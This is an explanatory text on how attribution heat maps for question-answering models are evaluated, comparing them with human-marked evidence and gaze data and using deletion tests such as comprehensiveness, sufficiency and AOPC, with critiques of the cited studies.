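For BoolQ, three crowdworkers marked all the evidence in each of 199 test passages. Comparing each worker with the majority of the three gave a kappa of 0.62 and a token F1 of 0.62. Because the majority includes the worker's own vote, two workers compared directly would probably agree less. For MultiRC, members of the research team marked 99 documents again, and their marks matched the existing rationales with a kappa of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.75. People reached an F1 of about 0.87 on the answers in SQuAD, so they seem to agree less about the evidence for an answer than about the answer itself, although the datasets differ in other ways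 too.

To compare heat maps with these rationales, DeYoung and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Source of the token scores | BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.525 | 0.244 |
| Gradient | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| LIME | 0.073 | 0.208 |
| Random scores | 0.074 | 0.186 |

As expected, a random ranking scores roughly the share of tokens in the rationale, which is about 7 percent for BoolQ and 18 percent for MultiRC. On MultiRC, none of the methods is far above chance. On BoolQ, gradients and LIME are at chance, but attention scores seven times as high.

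The BoolQ result is odd because the model's attention matched the human evidence, yet its answers were no better than guesses. The passages were too long for BERT, so the researchers used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Its F1, averaged over the two possible answers, was 0.471, and random guessing would give about 0.5. The same mismatch appeared on the only other dataset where they used an LSTM, a set of articles about clinical trials, where agreement with the human evidence was 0.506 for attention and 0.014 for random scores. Attention in such a network may simply be highest on text that resembles the question.

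DeYoung and colleagues take attention's higher agreement as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful. In their deletion tests on MultiRC, LIME did far better than attention.

### Evidence marked by the word

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) annotates questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset by linking phrases in the question to phrases in the passage. For a question about how many seats the University of Michigan's stadium has, the annotator selects the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601" from the passage, marks "107,601" as the answer and links "Its" to the stadium named in the question. A program then replaces the linked phrases with X and the answer with a placeholder. This leaves the pattern "X's official capacity is ANSWER", which is enough to answer "how many seats in X".

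Three of the paper's authors annotated 8,991 examples in this way. They judged that about 10 percent had no valid answer in the passage. Of the others, 77 percent had an explanation of this form, and the rest mostly needed several sentences. On 100 examples that all three annotated, pairs of annotators chose the same group 73.9 percent of the time. Where both thought an explanation was possible, their F1 was 88.4 percent for finding the phrases and 84.1 percent for linking them. These scores are higher than the agreement in ERASER, but they leave out the examples on which the annotators disagreed most.

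QED also records links between phrases, which heat maps cannot express. A heat map can give "Its" a high score, but it cannot show that the word matters because it refers to the stadium. An experimenter could compare the scores with the marked phrases, but not with the links between them. Lamm and colleagues therefore trained models to produce QED explanations directly.

The benchmark closest to SQuAD is from *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022). It covers three tasks in English and Chinese. For reading comprehension, the researchers drew all the original English items at random from SQuAD 2.0 (1,500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions) and took the Chinese items from DuReader. Annotators wrote at least one altered version of each item, for example changing "What part of France were the Normans located?" to "Where in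 France were the Normans located?" The final English set has 1,969 pairs of original and altered items.

Two language students marked the rationales word by word, given the correct answer. The marked words had to be enough for a person to find the answer, contain nothing superfluous and cover all the evidence. The paper calls the first criterion sufficiency and the last comprehensiveness, but here they are human judgments, not deletion tests. Three experienced annotators then scored every rationale. A rationale passed only if all three gave it the top score for sufficiency and had no more than slight doubt about the other two criteria. The students revised those that failed, and the researchers discarded any that still failed after three rounds. The benchmark has these scores instead of an agreement statistic, so it does not show how often two people working independently would have marked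 the same words.

Wang and colleagues checked the rationales by giving them to the models without the rest of the text. The F1 of RoBERTa-base, a transformer similar to BERT, rose from 71.7 to 80.8 percent. This rise is weaker support for the rationales than it appears, because they make up only about a tenth of the input, and removing the rest also removes most of the wrong answers that the model could choose. The researchers also warn that such inputs are unlike normal text.

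To score a heat map, they kept its top 10.4 percent of tokens, the average length of a human rationale, and computed the token F1 against the human rationale. They also measured consistency, or how closely the token rankings for an altered item and its original match. For each rank i, they calculated the share of the altered item's top i tokens that were also in the original's top i, then averaged these shares. All figures below are percentages for the English items.

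| Model | Integrated gradients, F1 | Attention, F1 | Integrated gradients, consistency | Attention, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40.7 | 19.9 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 42.1 | 22.6 | 66.9 | 55.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 18.0 | 26.6 | 18.0 | 76.0 |

Choosing a tenth of the tokens at random would give an F1 of about 10 percent, so even the best result is modest. Integrated gradients agrees with people much less on RoBERTa-large than on RoBERTa-base, although the larger model answers more questions correctly. The lower F1 could mean that the larger model relies on different words or that the method fails on it. The drop in consistency from 66.9 to 18.0 suggests that the method fails, since most of the edits left the correct answer unchanged.

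Consistency alone does not show that an explanation is faithful, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness. A program that ranked the words alphabetically would be almost perfectly consistent, because most of the words are the same in both versions. The LSTM's attention has the highest consistency in the table, 88.3, but one of the lowest F1 scores.

### Eye movements

After reading, annotators decide which words mattered, and they may leave out words that they used without noticing. Eye tracking records where people look while they read. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the eye movements of 23 native English speakers who read 32 film plots of 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. They compared models only with data from the sessions in which readers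 could see the plot, the question and five possible answers together.

The researchers counted how often readers looked at each word and divided by the total to get a probability distribution over the words. They did the same with attention weights from nine LSTMs, nine convolutional networks and nine XLNet transformers. They then used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the average human and average model distributions were.

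The LSTMs and convolutional networks answered better on the plots where their attention was closer to human gaze. The rank correlation between the divergence of attention from gaze and the number of models that answered correctly was −0.73 for the LSTMs and −0.72 for the convolutional networks. For XLNet it was −0.16, which is not statistically significant. XLNet was the most accurate, with 91 percent on the validation set against 84 percent for the LSTMs, yet its attention was significantly less like human gaze than theirs.

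The study's design weakens this contrast. Sood and colleagues chose half of the plots because most of the LSTMs and convolutional networks had failed on them, and the other half because most had succeeded. The XLNet models got nearly everything right, so their accuracy varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The study also tested only raw attention weights, so its results don't cover gradients, LRP or occlusion.

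Gaze is also a doubtful marker of evidence. Sood and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers looked longer at rare words, at important clauses they had to integrate and at the ends of sentences, where they drew inferences. Gaze therefore partly measures effort. In the bridge passage, readers might look longer at "repainted" than at "opened" because "repainted" is rarer. Readers in the study also spent little time on pronouns, presumably because they were easy to resolve, but the answer about the Michigan stadium depends on "Its".

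Gaze may not reveal whether a reader has understood the text. *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024) tried to predict from eye movements how well readers would do on single questions about a paragraph. The task proved very difficult, and the paper leaves open whether eye movements contain enough information for this. At best, gaze records where people spent effort, so a heat map that differs from it may still be right about the model.

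### Labels made by language models

Human annotation is slow, and language models can now do it. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built 2,000 test passages to evaluate a new attribution method. Their method measures how much information can flow from a token to the target through the attention layers. It multiplies this by a weighted sum of the curvature of the output with respect to the token's embedding and the change in the model's prediction when the token is masked.

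Each test passage starts with a piece of a story from the NarrativeQA dataset, which serves as a distractor, followed by text from SciQ, a dataset of science questions, which contains the answer. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, and the next sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves of a plant. The question asks where photosynthesis takes place, and the researchers explain the first token of the model's answer.

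GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking separately marked the answer and the minimum evidence for it in the science part, and the researchers kept only the tokens that both had marked. The two models agreed closely, with an F1 of 0.91 and a kappa of 0.89, well above the human figures in ERASER. But both models come from OpenAI and may share biases and errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between two independent people. Keeping only the shared tokens cannot correct a mistake that both models made.

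The labels also share a basic limitation of human rationales, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked what a reader needs without examining the models under test. The tested models may already have known about photosynthesis and needed little from the passage. Pramanik and colleagues sometimes call the labels human-annotated, which could mislead readers about their origin.

The paper's main score on these passages is the attribution on the science part minus the attribution on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, the next best method between 3.35 and 3.78, and integrated gradients and attention rollout below zero. But the paper says that a passage's token scores sum to one, and HETA's token scores are never negative, so the difference for HETA cannot exceed 1. The calculation must have differed from the description, which makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret.

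This score may not use the labels at all. According to the paper's text, it counts the annotated tokens in the science part, but the formula counts the tokens that the attribution method selects there. If the formula is correct, the score measures only whether a method favors the science part over the story. Since the science part always comes second, a program that ranked later tokens higher would do well without using the model. Putting the story second in half of the passages would remove this advantage.

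### When a faithful heat map should disagree

DeYoung and colleagues accept that agreement with human rationales cannot show what a model relied on. If the model uses a shortcut, agreement is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

For the model that returns the first year in the passage, a faithful heat map assigns no weight to "bridge" and "opened", two of the three words in the human rationale. Anyone who picked the attribution method that agrees best with people would therefore favor one that hides the shortcut by highlighting words the model ignores.

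Accuracy on SQuAD does not establish that a model uses the right evidence, because a shortcut can also produce correct answers. If a model does use the right evidence most of the time, as some accurate models may, agreement with marked evidence is a fair guide to faithfulness on average. Before relying on agreement, the experimenter would need to show independently what the model depends on.

Agreement is a more suitable measure when the aim is to help a reader check an answer. Someone who doubts that the bridge opened in 1932 wants to find the words that settle the matter and cares little how the model found them. There is some evidence that such help works. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw only the human rationales from MultiRC judged the candidate answers accurately and confidently. In a large user study, Lamm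 and colleagues found that QED explanations made untrained people significantly better at spotting a model's errors.

Neither result is about heat maps, however, and a reader who only wants evidence does not need an attribution method. A separate system trained on human rationales could find the relevant sentences without access to the model that gave the answer. DeYoung and colleagues trained such a system, which reached a token F1 of 0.41 on MultiRC. It would be fair to expect attribution methods to outperform this kind of system before recommending them for finding evidence.

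The two aims most clearly require different evidence when the model is wrong. If it answers "1975", a reader needs to see "opened in 1932" to reject the answer, whereas a developer needs to see the cause of the error, which may be the word "repainted" or the position of the year at the end of the passage.

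## Deletion tests and how they are computed

A deletion test checks whether a heat map reflects the model's behavior by removing words from the input and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changes. Suppose a model answers "1975" and the heat map gives "repainted" a high score. Removing that word should make "1975" less probable. If the probability barely changes, the heat map is probably wrong about the model. The test needs no annotation, so it works for wrong answers as well as right ones, as Jacovi and Goldberg require.

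### The procedure

The test became popular in image classification, where researchers call it pixel-flipping. On text it has five steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and note its answer and the probability of that answer.
2. Rank the tokens by attribution score, highest first.
3. Remove the top-ranked tokens up to some share of the input, or replace them with a placeholder.
4. Run the model again and record how far the probability of the original answer has changed.
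5. Repeat with larger shares and average over the questions in the dataset.

Step 4 has to use the original answer, even if the model now gives a different one. Suppose removing "1932" makes the model answer "1975" with a probability of 0.90. The model's confidence in its top answer could then be unchanged, even though the probability of "1932" had fallen sharply.

Step 3 requires several choices. Removing a word shortens the text and shifts every later word to a new position, while replacing it with a mask token or a vector of zeros keeps the positions unchanged. Either way, the model receives a text unlike those it was trained on. The result also depends on how the test breaks ties in the ranking. Method A gives a score of 0 to six of the ten words in the bridge passage, and Method B to seven. If the test deletes half of the passage using B's ranking, it has to choose two of the five words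 arbitrarily from the seven tied at 0.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The two standard measures come from DeYoung and colleagues. Let f(x) be the probability of the model's original answer given the input x, and let rₖ be the k tokens with the highest scores. The input without those tokens is x∖rₖ. Then

comprehensiveness(k) = f(x) − f(x∖rₖ)

sufficiency(k) = f(x) − f(rₖ)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top tokens go. It should be high, because a heat map that found what the answer depended on leaves the model with little to go on. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top tokens stay. It should be low, because those tokens ought to be enough for the same answer. (The name is confusing, since a low value means that the tokens are sufficient.)

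For the bridge question, suppose that the model gives these probabilities to "1932", with the question left intact each time:

| Words of the passage in the input | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|
| All | 0.90 |
| All except "1932" | 0.05 |
| All except "opened" | 0.60 |
| All except "1932" and "opened" | 0.04 |
| Only "1932" | 0.70 |
| Only "opened" | 0.01 |
| Only "1932" and "opened" | 0.85 |

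Method A ranks "1932" first and "opened" second, and Method B ranks them the other way round. This gives the following results:

| Measure | Method | One token | Two tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | A | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.855 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | B | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
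| Sufficiency (lower is better) | B | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Method A does better on both measures, but only because of the one-token column. With two tokens, the methods select the same words and get the same results, so a test using only two tokens would have shown no difference between them.

The number of tokens deleted, k, can also change which method scores best. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review of explanation methods, reports an experiment on image classifiers in which integrated gradients produced by far the steepest fall at first but then levelled off. DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways to choose k. One is to set k to the average length of a human rationale in the dataset, which gives a single deletion per example. The other is to delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens in turn and average the five results. They call this average the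 area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

Their formula for the AOPC has a quirk. With k now numbering the five deletion levels, it reads

AOPC = (1 / (5 + 1)) · Σₖ₌₀⁵ [f(x) − f(x∖rₖ)]

The sum has six terms, the first presumably with nothing deleted. That term is zero for comprehensiveness, so the result is five sixths of the average over the other five levels. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) describes the AOPC as the average over the five levels. The difference does not affect which method scores best within one study, but it matters when comparing figures from two papers.

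The five levels also suit some datasets better than others. In the AtMan experiment, the SQuAD passages averaged about 153 tokens and the answers 3.4. Deleting one percent of such a passage removes one or two tokens, while deleting five percent removes about eight, more than twice the length of the average answer. If a method ranks the words of the answer first, they are deleted by the second level, and the last three levels mostly repeat that result. The AOPC on SQuAD therefore depends heavily on whether a method finds the answer, and much less on how it ranks the other evidence.

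On MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues obtained these AOPC values:

| Source of the token scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random scores | 0.029 | 0.081 |

The random scores, averaged over ten runs, are the baseline for interpreting the rest of the table. For example, a comprehensiveness of 0.036 has to be compared with the 0.029 obtained by deleting words at random. Attention agreed best with the human rationales on this dataset, but deleting its top words had barely more effect than deleting random ones.

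LIME's sufficiency is negative, meaning the model was more confident with only LIME's top words than with the whole passage. Lower scores are treated as better, so this counts as an excellent result, even though a heat map could achieve it by picking only words that favour the answer and omitting words that influenced the model against it. LIME also has an advantage in deletion tests because it calculates its scores by masking words and rerunning the model.

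A deletion test also needs a model that uses the passage. On BoolQ, where the model was guessing, all three methods had a comprehensiveness between 0.010 and 0.028. The model's answers hardly depended on any of the words, so the test had little to detect.

### Deleting in both orders

One can delete the tokens one at a time and plot the probability of the answer after each step, instead of averaging a few levels. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives the usual definition. The tokens are sorted from most to least relevant, and the curve plots the model's output after the first k tokens are replaced with a placeholder, for k from 1 to the length of the input. A smaller area under this curve is better because it means the probability fell early.

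The experimenter can also delete the least relevant tokens first. The probability should then stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. This second curve contains the same information as sufficiency, because keeping only the top k tokens in a passage of n is the same as deleting the n − k tokens with the lowest scores. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), which applies such tests to film reviews, similarly notes that building an input up and taking it apart can produce the same series of inputs in reverse order.

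Deleting tokens from the top of the ranking and deleting them from the bottom can give conflicting results. For example, a passage may give the opening date twice when the model needs only one mention. If the heat map ranks the two mentions first and second, it appears to fail when the top token is deleted, because the answer doesn't change, but appears to succeed when tokens are deleted from the bottom, because the answer survives until the last token is gone. The reverse happens when the model needs two words together, since removing either one destroys the answer and keeping only one is not enough to preserve it.

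Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the two orders in a measure called Symmetric Relevance Gain. It is the area between the curves, that is, the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve. It has a simple relation to the measures above. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels f(x):

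comprehensiveness(k) − sufficiency(k) = f(rₖ) − f(x∖rₖ)

The average of this difference over every k from 0 to n equals the area between the curves divided by the number of steps. The bridge example uses only one and two tokens, so its average is a rough substitute: 0.855 − 0.125 = 0.73 for A and 0.58 − 0.47 = 0.11 for B.

The combined measure is zero on average for a random ranking, because deleting from the top and deleting from the bottom then have the same average effect and the two curves coincide. Reversing a ranking swaps the curves and changes the measure's sign. A negative value therefore means that the ranking is worse than random. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can show this only with a separate random baseline.

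### Choices that question answering forces

**Words of the answer.** A deletion test partly shares the weakness of the span mask it is meant to improve on. The string-matching program would rank "1932" first and get the same one-token results as Method A, 0.85 and 0.20. One remedy is to delete only words outside the answer. A and B then both delete "opened" first and get a comprehensiveness of 0.30, which shows that A's whole advantage in the one-token test came from the answer word.

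Removing the answer also creates a technical problem for a span predictor, which can only select positions in the text. If "1932" is deleted, its probability is zero by definition. Masking the word keeps its position, but the model then has to assign a probability to a mask token.

**Words of the question.** If the test can delete "When" or "bridge" from the question, the prompt may no longer specify what to answer. The probability of "1932" will probably fall, but this shows only that a model needs a question. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, delete only from the passage, because cutting tokens just before the point where the model has to answer leaves a broken sentence there, which distorts the result. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, rank all the sentences of the prompt, including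 the question in their examples. A method that ranks the question first then scores well because the probability falls early. However, if the question is protected from deletion, the test can no longer check the scores that a heat map gives to the question's words.

The simplest way to combine a span predictor's start and end probabilities is to multiply them. This matches how BERT ranks spans, since it adds their start and end logits, which corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. An experimenter can also average the drops in the two probabilities. Suppose both probabilities are 0.90 and a deletion reduces the start probability to 0.50 but leaves the end probability unchanged. The product falls from 0.81 to 0.45, a drop of 0.36, while the average drop is 0.20. Two studies with the same model and heat maps could therefore report quite different figures, depending on which method they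 use.

**Answers of several tokens.** For a generated answer y₁, …, y_T, the experimenter can feed the original answer back to the model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the model writes "1932" as "19" followed by "32". The token "19" is easy to predict for any twentieth-century date, and after "19", the probability of "32" may be high or low regardless of the passage. A deletion can therefore have a large effect on one token and none on the other.

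Long answers have lower total log-probabilities than short ones. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · log p(y | x))

If an answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.11. If a deletion cuts the second token's probability to 0.09, the perplexity rises to 3.51. In long answers, averaging can hide the change in the one token that matters. For example, "According to the passage, the bridge opened in 1932" contains one date and many words that the model could write from the question alone.

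Using log-probability also changes which deletions count most. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.90 to 0.45, even though the answer in the first case was already unlikely. Log-probability has no lower limit, so a few answers with tiny probabilities can dominate an average.

The third option is to let the model write a new answer and measure its overlap with the old one, for example with the F1 score from SQuAD. Only this option works when a model's developer doesn't release its probabilities, but it is also the coarsest. Deleting "opened" lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.90 to 0.60, but "1932" is still the most probable answer, so the overlap stays perfect and the test records no effect. The test can also record an effect when the answer has only been reworded, since "1932" and "It opened in 1932" overlap only partly.

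### Soft deletion

All of these tests use only the order of the scores. If Method A had given "1932" a score of 0.26 instead of 0.50, every result above would be the same. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes soft deletion, which also uses the size of the scores, to set how much of each token's embedding to remove.

For each number in the embedding, the test draws a 1 or a 0 at random and multiplies the number by it, so the number either stays or becomes zero. With aᵢ for the score of token i, the probability that a number stays is

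- aᵢ for soft sufficiency, so that important tokens keep more of their embeddings
- 1 − aᵢ for soft comprehensiveness, so that important tokens lose more

Soft comprehensiveness with Method A's scores removes about half of the embedding of "1932", a quarter of "opened", 15 percent of "bridge" and a tenth of "1975". The six words with a score of 0 under Method A stay whole. With Method B's scores, it removes 30 percent of "1932" and 45 percent of "opened". The experimenter no longer has to choose k, but the scores must lie between 0 and 1, and two methods may remove different total amounts of the input.

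Zhao and Aletras also rescale their results, for both hard and soft deletion. They divide each fall in probability by the fall when every embedding is set to zero. This gives the comprehensiveness score, but for sufficiency they also subtract the result from 1, so a higher sufficiency is better in their paper, the opposite of the original definition. If the answer "1932" had a probability of 0.01 with every embedding zeroed, the divisor would be 0.89. Method A's one-token results would become 0.85 / 0.89 = 0.96 for comprehensiveness and 1 − 0.20 / 0.89 = 0.78 for sufficiency.

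To find out whether soft deletion is a better test, Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity, a measure from earlier work. They paired each real heat map with a random one for the same input and counted how often the test rated the real one as more faithful. They covered five attribution methods and four classification datasets, including MultiRC, where RoBERTa classified each candidate answer as true or false.

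| Measure | Average of four datasets | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, hard | 0.394 | 0.434 |
| Comprehensiveness, soft | 0.529 | 0.406 |
| Sufficiency, hard | 0.349 | 0.282 |
| Sufficiency, soft | 0.462 | 0.527 |

Soft deletion does better on average, but both hard measures are well below the 0.5 expected from random choice, and soft comprehensiveness is only just above it. Ties may explain part of this. The formulas treat any rise in probability as zero, so two heat maps can easily both score zero, and the calculation counts a tie as a failure. Many of the real heat maps may also have been no better than random, in which case a good test should not have scored them higher.

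The evidence on question answering is mixed. On MultiRC, soft deletion greatly improved sufficiency but made comprehensiveness slightly worse. (The paper's text gives soft sufficiency as the exception on MultiRC, but this contradicts its own table.) The result comes from true-or-false judgments, so it isn't direct evidence about span extraction.

Zhao and Aletras also observe that on MultiRC, the hard-deletion measures rise as the rationale grows from 20 to 30 percent of the passage, while diagnosticity falls. The higher values are therefore less trustworthy as a reason to choose the longer rationale.

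### Predicting the effect of random deletions

Deleting from the top or bottom of a ranking tests only a few of the possible deletions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a test that covers a wider range. In each of many trials, it removes a random selection of sentences from the passage and records the probability the model then gives its original response. The sum of the remaining sentences' attribution scores serves as the prediction of that probability. The final figure is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities.

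The bridge passage has only one sentence, but the same calculation works for words. Removing neither, either or both of "1932" and "opened" gives four inputs. The probability actually falls by 0 with nothing removed, 0.30 without "opened", 0.85 without "1932" and 0.86 without both. Method A predicts falls in proportion to 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which is the right order, so its rank correlation is 1. Method B predicts falls in proportion to 0, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.75, which swaps the two middle inputs, so its rank correlation is 0.8.

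This test can expose mistakes that a ranking test misses. Sentences near the bottom of the list rarely affect the result of a ranking test, but in this test an error in any sentence's score affects about the same number of predictions. The test also checks whether scores can be added together. If one sentence has a score of 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each, removing the two together should have a larger effect than removing the first.

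No list of scores can pass the test perfectly when the parts of a passage do not act independently. If two sentences both give the opening date, deleting one does no damage, but equal scores predict half the damage of deleting both. A low correlation may therefore reflect the limits of heat maps in general rather than a fault in one method. The test also suits some methods better than others. ContextCite calculates its scores by fitting a linear model to the effects of random deletions, much as LIME does with words, so it optimises nearly the same thing that the test measures.

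### Token deletion on SQuAD 2.0

Jantsch and colleagues ran deletion tests in both orders on SQuAD 2.0 to evaluate a new method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP). LTP takes the vector the model uses to compute the answer token's logit, carries it backward through the layers, and multiplies the result with each token's embedding to get a score. Like gradient times input, it needs one forward and one backward pass. On Llama 3.1, LTP scored the SQuAD data in 129 seconds, while a method that reruns the model for each token took about 90 minutes.

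The researchers used only answerable questions with answers of one or two words. They replaced the embeddings of selected passage tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct answer token. "Disruption" is the area under the probability curve when they remove the top-ranked tokens. "Recovery" is the area when they keep only those tokens. The total is recovery minus disruption, in effect the area between the curves for the two deletion orders. The table gives all three measures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the total for three other models. DePass is a rival method that splits the model's internal states into the contributions of single tokens.

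| Method | Disruption, Llama 3.1 | Recovery, Llama 3.1 | Total, Llama 3.1 | Total, Llama 2 7B | Total, Qwen3 4B | Total, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.64 | 52.39 | 1.75 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| Mean attention | 17.06 | 89.46 | 72.40 | 27.87 | 79.86 | 55.21 |
| Attention rollout | 40.58 | 69.43 | 28.85 | 4.71 | 22.31 | 28.94 |
| Gradient | 49.95 | 46.68 | −3.27 | −1.39 | −22.33 | −3.63 |
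| Gradient times input | 34.07 | 63.22 | 29.15 | 2.43 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.92 | 79.53 | 61.61 | 16.21 | 8.60 | 47.31 |
| DePass | 19.29 | 78.45 | 59.16 | 14.87 | 52.45 | 46.01 |
| LTP | 17.73 | 92.51 | 74.78 | 32.35 | 81.93 | 62.91 |

The random scores give totals close to zero, as they should. LTP has the highest total on every model. Mean attention, which averages the last token's attention to each earlier token, is always second, 2 to 8 points behind. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, it has a better disruption score than LTP. This is a surprisingly strong result for such a crude method, since mean attention does not depend on which answer the experimenter wants to explain.

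The short answers may explain this. A model that copies a date from the passage probably attends strongly to that date just before writing it, so a method that finds the date does well in both deletion orders. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, LTP's total on Llama 3.1 was 30.17, while mean attention's was only 11.53. SQuAD with one- and two-word answers is therefore an easy setting that doesn't distinguish well between the better methods.

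Totals are not comparable between models. LTP's recovery on Llama 2 is only 36.08, although the curve ends with the full passage. The correct token may have had a low probability even with the full passage, perhaps because a chat model tends to begin its reply with other words. The ranking of methods within a model is more informative. Integrated gradients does well on Llama 3.1 and badly on Qwen3. Its results also varied by model when Achtibat and colleagues compared heat maps with the answer span, where it did well on Mixtral and badly on Flan-T5-XL.

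Jantsch and colleagues give neither the number of SQuAD questions nor error margins, so it is hard to tell whether a lead of 2 points is reliable. They adopt AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax but do not compare their method with AttnLRP, which is probably its closest competitor. They also measure the probability of the correct answer, but the paper does not describe limiting the SQuAD test to questions the model got right, as it does for another dataset. Where a model answered a SQuAD question wrongly, the test concerns an answer it did not give.

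The method and the test are also mismatched, because LTP explains the answer's logit while the test measures its probability. A word that supports both dates equally could get a high LTP score, but deleting it would not change the probability, so the test would count the score as a mistake.

### Sentence deletion on questions with several steps

Walker and Ewetz study answers that a model reaches by writing out its reasoning first. An ordinary attribution method can score the prompt sentences for each sentence the model writes, but the usual practice is to use only the scores for the final answer and ignore the reasoning in between. Suppose the model draws its first reasoning sentence entirely from prompt sentence 1, then bases its answer 70 percent on that reasoning and 30 percent on prompt sentence 2. The direct scores are 0 for prompt sentence 1 and 0.3 for prompt sentence 2, so prompt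 sentence 1 looks irrelevant.

Their method, CAGE, passes the credit on. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. It then adds up the influence along every path from the prompt to the answer. In the example, sentence 1 receives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and sentence 2 keeps 0.3, which reverses their order. With A as the matrix of direct influences and I as the identity matrix, the total influence is

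Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths with one step in between, and so on.

The test uses 500 questions from MorehopQA, a dataset that combines looking up facts with further reasoning. One question asks how many letters are between the first and last letters of the first name of a film's director. The model has to find the film, then the director, Martha Coolidge, and then count the letters in "arth". The test replaces whole prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and leaves earlier replacements in place. The table shows the area under the resulting probability curve, a measure called RISE, where lower is better.

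| Underlying method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Sentence occlusion | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

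CAGE improved every method here, and did the same on two smaller models, Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, and on a second measure, MAS, which takes the size of the scores into account. In total, it improved the result in all 40 comparisons on MorehopQA. Some improvements were small. For context length probing on Qwen 3 4B, RISE fell only from 0.194 to 0.187. The comparisons are not independent, since they share questions and models, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be chance.

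The differences between the underlying methods are harder to trust. Sentence occlusion replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the fall in probability, just as the test does. Context length probing replaces sentences in the same way but measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next words. Both beat integrated gradients by a wide margin, and at least part of that margin may come from their similarity to the test. Walker and Ewetz report no result for a random order of sentences, so the table does not show how much of the fall in probability would occur even with a random ranking.

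CAGE's advantage depends on which text the test scores. The paper says the test measures the probability of generating the original output. If that output includes the reasoning as well as the answer, deleting a sentence that the model used early on directly lowers the score, and a method that gives credit to such sentences will do better. If only the final answer is scored and the written reasoning stays in the input, the model can copy "Martha" from that reasoning, and deleting the sentence about the director might have little effect.

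## Deleted words and inputs the model was not trained on

Deleting "opened" from the bridge passage leaves "The bridge in 1932 and was repainted in 1975." In the example, this lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.90 to 0.60. The probability may fall because the deleted word linked the date to the question, or because the text is now ungrammatical. The model was trained on few such texts, so its output may be erratic. Comprehensiveness is 0.30 in either case, because a deletion test measures only the total change. The out-of-distribution objection to deletion tests is that they do not separate the effect of the missing information from the effect of the strange text.

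Comparing with random deletions solves only part of the problem, since some deletions damage the text more than others. Without "and", the passage reads "The bridge opened in 1932 was repainted in 1975", which is still grammatical. A method that ranked verbs first might therefore beat random deletion even if its ranking had nothing to do with the model.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect for images. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each picture with a constant value, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the drop came mainly from the mismatch with the training data. A short passage has much less redundancy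 than a photograph, so the relative effects of lost information and mismatch may be quite different for text.

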